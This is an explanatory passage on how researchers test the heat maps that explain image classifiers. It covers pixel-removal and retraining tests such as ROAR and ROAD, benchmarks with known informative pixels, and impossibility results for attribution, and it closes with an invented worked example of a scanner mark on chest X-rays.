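*Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) adapted the horse experiment to a model that learns to separate unusual images from normal ones. With horses as the unusual class, the model's heat maps highlighted watermarks and the bars and fences in many of the pictures. These features plausibly help to recognise horse photographs in this dataset, but they also have sharp edges, so the maps could have highlighted them for either reason. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a second model trained on data in which watermarks, bars and fences were equally common in both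 groups.

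## How can a highlighted region be tested?

A heat map highlighted the source tag on the horse photographs, but researchers had to edit photographs to show that the tag influenced the classifier. Researchers also test highlighted regions by training new models on partly erased data, and by building datasets in which they already know which pixels are informative. These tests measure different things, so a map can pass one and fail another.

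### Removing pixels and querying the same model

In the deletion test, a small area under the class-probability curve counts as good, because it means removing the highest-scored pixels quickly lowers that probability. In the insertion test, which starts with a blank or blurred image, a large area counts as good.

The two tests can disagree when the evidence is redundant. Suppose a photograph shows two monkeys, each filling a tenth of the image. The network gives "monkey" a probability of 1 if at least one complete monkey is visible, and 0 otherwise. One map ranks the left monkey first, then the background, then the right monkey. Another ranks the left monkey first, then the right monkey, then the background. Both maps score 0.9 on insertion, because a complete monkey is visible once the first tenth of the pixels has been inserted. On deletion, the first map scores 0.9 and the second 0.1.

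Sensitivity-N removes random sets of features and correlates their total score with the drop in output. In a linear model, setting features to zero lowers the output by exactly the sum of weight times value over those features, so a map of weight times value has a perfect correlation of 1. In the two-feature problem, this map still gives the suppressor x₂ a non-zero score.

All three tests query the existing model, which is their main advantage. Their weakness, as Zhang and colleagues point out, is that the output may change because the model was not trained on altered images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured the size of this effect. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on such images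 reached 63.5%. Most of the fall therefore came from the images being unfamiliar, not from lost information.

### Training a new model on what remains

Hooker and colleagues address this problem with ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test. For every training and test image, they rank the pixels by attributed importance and replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour. They then train a ResNet-50 from scratch on the modified images, five times for each setting. If the map is good, accuracy should fall faster than it does when pixels are ranked randomly or by an edge filter, neither of which uses the model.

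The table shows accuracy after removing the top 90% of pixels. Food 101 contains photographs of dishes, and Birdsnap contains photographs of bird species. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients from noisy copies of an image before averaging them, and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7% | 84.5% | 66.7% |
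| Random | 63.5% | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| Edge filter | 65.9% | 69.6% | 44.3% |
| Gradient | 66.8% | 78.4% | 56.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2% | 80.9% | 60.3% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4% | 75.7% | 59.8% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1% | 8.3% | 12.4% |
| VarGrad | 10.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% |

The three basic methods generally did worse than a random ranking. The exception was with 10% of the pixels removed, when Guided Backpropagation beat the random ranking on all three datasets, by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points. Hooker and colleagues say the methods did worse at every level of removal, but this exception appears in their own figures.

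The poor result is partly due to the signs of the scores. The ranking treated pixels with strongly negative scores as the least important. When the researchers squared each score before ranking, the basic methods did slightly better than random. The arrangement of the pixels probably matters too. When a map's highest scores are scattered, most of the removed pixels still have a nearly identical neighbor in the image. Removing the pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects. ROAR may therefore favor compact regions as well as informative ones, which would also explain why blurring helped the InputIBA maps.

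### A different model, and redundant features

Like DiffROAR, ROAR measures what a new network can learn about the true label. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes a way to choose baselines for attribution, describes ROAR as indicating the key features of a dataset more than those of a particular model. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model isn't the one that produced the map, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model.

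That is reasonable for an accurate model, but not for a bad one. For the model that outputs the irrelevant coin flip B instead of A, the copy of the label, ROAR rejects a correct map because a new model is just as accurate without B. It gives the best possible score to a map that highlights A, which the original model ignores. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows that the problem can affect accurate models too. If a model uses only x₁ and a new model can do equally well with x₂, ROAR wrongly rejects a map that highlights x₁.

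Hooker and colleagues tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features, of which four contained the signal. They deliberately ranked the other 12 as most important. A retrained linear model lost no accuracy until all 12 were removed, while the original model's accuracy fell quickly. They conclude that only ROAR exposed the bad ranking. But the 12 features contain noise that also affects the four, so the original model can use them as suppressors to cancel that noise. A retrained model can cancel most of it by comparing the four signal features with one another. Both results could therefore be correct, because the original model used features that a retrained model doesn't need.

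The new model can't always compensate for the loss of a suppressor. In the two-feature problem, removing x₂ lowers accuracy by ten percentage points even after retraining, so x₂ counts as important under ROAR.

### The shape of the hole

Puli and colleagues showed that ROAR can give a high score to a selection that encodes the label. The shape of the removed region can also make a good map look bad. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analyse this effect with the identity

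I(C;x′) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′).

Here C is the true label, M is the mask, and x′ is the image after removal and filling. The left side determines how accurate a retrained model can be. The second term on the right is the information the mask alone carries about the label, and the last term can cancel it.

Suppose the label is whether an object is on the left or the right, and a map correctly marks the object in every image. If grey replaces the object, the grey patch still shows which side the object was on. The identity then gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit, so accuracy stays at 100% and the map fails ROAR. If the fill blends perfectly into the background, the identity gives 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 bits, the correct result.

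The first term, I(C;x′|M), is zero whenever the mask alone determines the label, even if the object is still in full view. It is therefore not quite the quantity that a test should measure, although Rong and colleagues describe it that way.

To measure the leak, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for a classifier that saw the full images. The same leak may affect Hooker and colleagues' Birdsnap results. With the same SmoothGrad method, the highest-ranked tenth of the pixels gave 65.4% accuracy and the lowest-ranked tenth gave 64.5%, while a random tenth gave about 38%. Both ends of the ranking may be informative because strongly negative pixels come last, but the positions of the remaining pixels could also reveal the species.

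Rong and colleagues' alternative, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes removed pixels harder to detect. It sets each one to a weighted average of its neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. Where removed pixels touch, ROAD solves for their values together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't easily recognise the averages.

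The new filling made the results much more consistent. With a fixed colour and retraining, removing the most important pixels first ranked eight attribution methods very differently from removing the least important first, with a rank correlation of −0.01. The new filling raised this correlation to 0.61. It also made rankings with and without retraining similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts the time needed to test one method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

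Consistent rankings can still be wrong, and a correlation of 0.61 leaves a lot of disagreement. ROAD also doesn't retrain the model, so it goes back to querying the original model on altered images. It fills removed areas smoothly, so a large hole can still look unnatural.

### Tests with known answers

A test is easier to interpret if researchers know in advance where the information is. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, generate images as

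x = λ₁·a·y + λ₂·d·ρ + λ₃·η,

where y is the label (−1 or +1) and a is the pattern of pixels that contain it. The random number ρ is independent of the label and affects the pixels in a second pattern, d. The last term, η, is noise. Pixels in d but not in a can be suppressors for pixels that belong to both. A linear classifier is optimal, so the complexity of a deep network can't excuse a bad map. Most of the methods, which included LRP, LIME and SHAP, failed to distinguish the informative pixels from the suppressors.

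*XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) extends this test to non-linear problems, with images like those Gjølbye and colleagues used for PatternLocal. The images contain T and L shapes made of four blocks. In different versions, the shapes are added to the background, multiplied with it, or moved and rotated. In an exclusive-or version, every image contains both shapes, each lighter or darker than the background, and the label depends on whether they match in brightness. The background is random noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing correlates the pixels around a shape with the background under it, which makes those surrounding pixels suppressors.

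One study tested 16 attribution methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. Smoothing the background made the attribution maps worse in most cases. The share of importance inside the shapes fell most clearly when the shapes moved and rotated. A simple edge filter beat nearly all the methods on smoothed backgrounds, both for images with moving and rotating shapes and for the exclusive-or images. Networks with similar accuracy produced very different maps. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well on the linear problem and best on exclusive-or, but poorly on moving shapes.

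No single pixel is associated with the label in the exclusive-or task, so Clark and colleagues' correct answer for it does not agree with the association criterion, although they state that it does. It is unclear how far the results apply to photographs, because the moving shapes stood out more than most natural objects do, which favours edge filters. Clark and colleagues also accept that their benchmark may be too strict for real applications.

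Zhou and colleagues start from real photographs of birds. They weaken the link between the bird and its label by keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. They then alter part of every image in one class, for example by adding a watermark or changing the brightness. At r = 0.5, the bird does not help predict the new label, so a network can only become accurate by detecting the alteration.

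They trained 100 networks this way, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy on test images. None of the five attribution methods consistently put nearly all the importance inside the altered region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69% of the importance inside the region when it covered 40% of the image. A map with the same score everywhere would have put 40% there.

Zhou and colleagues treat all importance outside the region as misleading, which is too strict for some alterations. To judge whether a region is unusually bright, a network may need to use the surroundings as a suppressor. The watermark is a better test in this respect. Combining random labels with a near-perfect shortcut is also extreme, since most real datasets contain genuine evidence as well as shortcuts.

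The random labels nevertheless solve a problem with earlier benchmarks. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) also planted features and found that some methods were more likely to produce false positives. Zhou and colleagues object that a network could classify the backgrounds in such data without using the planted foreground object, so a map that ignores the object might be right.

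Khakzar and colleagues avoid this uncertainty in their tests with noise images by keeping the network fixed and optimising the patches, so the result concerns the model itself and doesn't depend on what training happened to teach it. To make a patch irrelevant to class a, they require that adding it leaves the output for a unchanged, both with and without a second patch that raises that output. But this condition applies only to the patch as a whole. A patch could meet it if one half raised the output and the other half lowered it by the same amount, and a map that highlighted both halves would then be correct.

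### What attribution scores can't settle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that applies even if a map contains no computational errors. Someone wants to know how a model's output responds when feature j moves by up to δ from its current value. There are two possible answers, such as "it rises" and "it falls", and the person has to choose between them from the attribution scores alone. The theorem has four conditions:

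- The method is complete, so its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline distribution.
- The method is linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the score it would get in its own function.
- The feature can take values beyond the δ-neighbourhood, and the baseline gives some probability to such values.
- The possible models include ones with either behaviour near the input and simple piecewise linear shapes elsewhere. Moderately large ReLU networks meet this condition.

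SHAP and Integrated Gradients are complete and linear. Under these conditions, for any rule that uses only their scores,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of being right across all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is its lowest probability of being right across all models with the second. If the rule is a coin toss, the two add up to exactly 1.

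Suppose a model f has one feature, with baseline x = 0 and input x = 1. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal f(1) − f(0). If two models both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, the feature gets a score of 1 in both, even if one model's output is rising at x = 1 and the other's is falling.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't mean SHAP fails on every network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, and tested how well each method predicted whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. The image experiments tested single pixels, but people usually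 want to know about whole regions.

The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient because the gradient isn't complete, and the gradient correctly describes the effect of sufficiently small changes. The theorem also doesn't apply to Grad-CAM or IBA, but that doesn't make them reliable. It concerns the model's behaviour near one input, so it doesn't establish which features are informative about the label.

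Querying the model directly can still answer these questions. For a model whose output can't change faster than some known rate L, Bilodeau and colleagues test random values of the feature and look for a change in output. With n queries, the test never raises a false alarm, and it detects a change of at least ε with probability at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. If L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a detection probability of at least 92%. The number of queries required grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing ten watermark pixels takes about 20,000 queries to reach a probability over 90%. Measuring the effect of one particular edit takes only two queries per image, one before the edit and one after.

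### An illustrative case: a scanner mark on X-rays

In this invented example, a network detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, half of which show the disease. One scanner prints a small mark in the upper left corner of its images. The mark is on 80% of the pneumonia images and 20% of the others, because that scanner is in the emergency department. The heat map highlights that corner.

First, the hospital's researchers replace the marked corner with the same corner from an unmarked X-ray, and they paste the mark onto unmarked images. As a control, they swap corners between unmarked images. If removing the mark lowers the average predicted probability of pneumonia from 0.75 to 0.55, while the control changes it by only 0.01, the network uses the mark. If the control has the same effect as removing the mark, the network might just be reacting to the edges of the pasted corner. If neither edit has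 an effect, the network might still use the mark when other traces of the scanner, such as its contrast, are missing.

Next, the researchers train new networks to find out what information the area carries about the true label. They use the same rectangle for every image, large enough to contain the mark wherever it occurs, so the rectangle's location can't encode the label. They train one network on only the rectangle, another on only the rest of the image, and a third on the whole image. They cover the hidden part with grey in both training and test images. They train each network several times because small differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

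Suppose the rectangle alone gives 80% accuracy, the rest of the image gives 85% and the whole image gives 89%. The rectangle then carries information about the label, some of which the rest doesn't provide. The rectangle may contain part of a shoulder as well as the mark, so the researchers measure its accuracy again with the mark edited out. If accuracy falls to 50%, the information came from the mark.

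| Does editing the mark change the output? | Is the rectangle alone better than chance? | Is the whole image better than the rest alone? | Explanation supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes or no | The network uses the mark as a shortcut |
| Yes | No | Yes | The mark is a suppressor, or is informative only in combination |
| Yes | No | No | The network responds to a mark that doesn't help prediction |
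| No | Yes | Yes or no | The data contain a shortcut, but there is no evidence that this network uses it |
| No | No | No | The highlight is probably an artefact |

Finally, the researchers repeat all the steps with the mark on half of the images in each class. They should get this balance by selecting existing X-rays, because pasting marks at random would break the link between the mark and the scanner, and the mark could then no longer act as a suppressor.

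If editing the mark no longer affects the new network's output and its heat map leaves the corner dark, the original highlight probably reflected the shortcut. If editing has no effect but the corner stays bright, the method tends to highlight the mark whether or not the network uses it, so the first map was weak evidence even though the first network did use the mark. If editing still changes the output and the whole image still gives better accuracy than the rest of the image alone, the mark is probably a suppressor. For example, the emergency scanner might produce brighter images, and the network would use the mark to correct for the extra brightness.

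The researchers could run these tests only because the map had highlighted the corner. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) present another way to find candidate regions, which highlights the parts of training images that most influenced the prediction for a given test image. They report that it revealed shortcuts based on small patches that conventional attribution methods missed. Its maps are also gradients, so the regions it highlights need the same tests.
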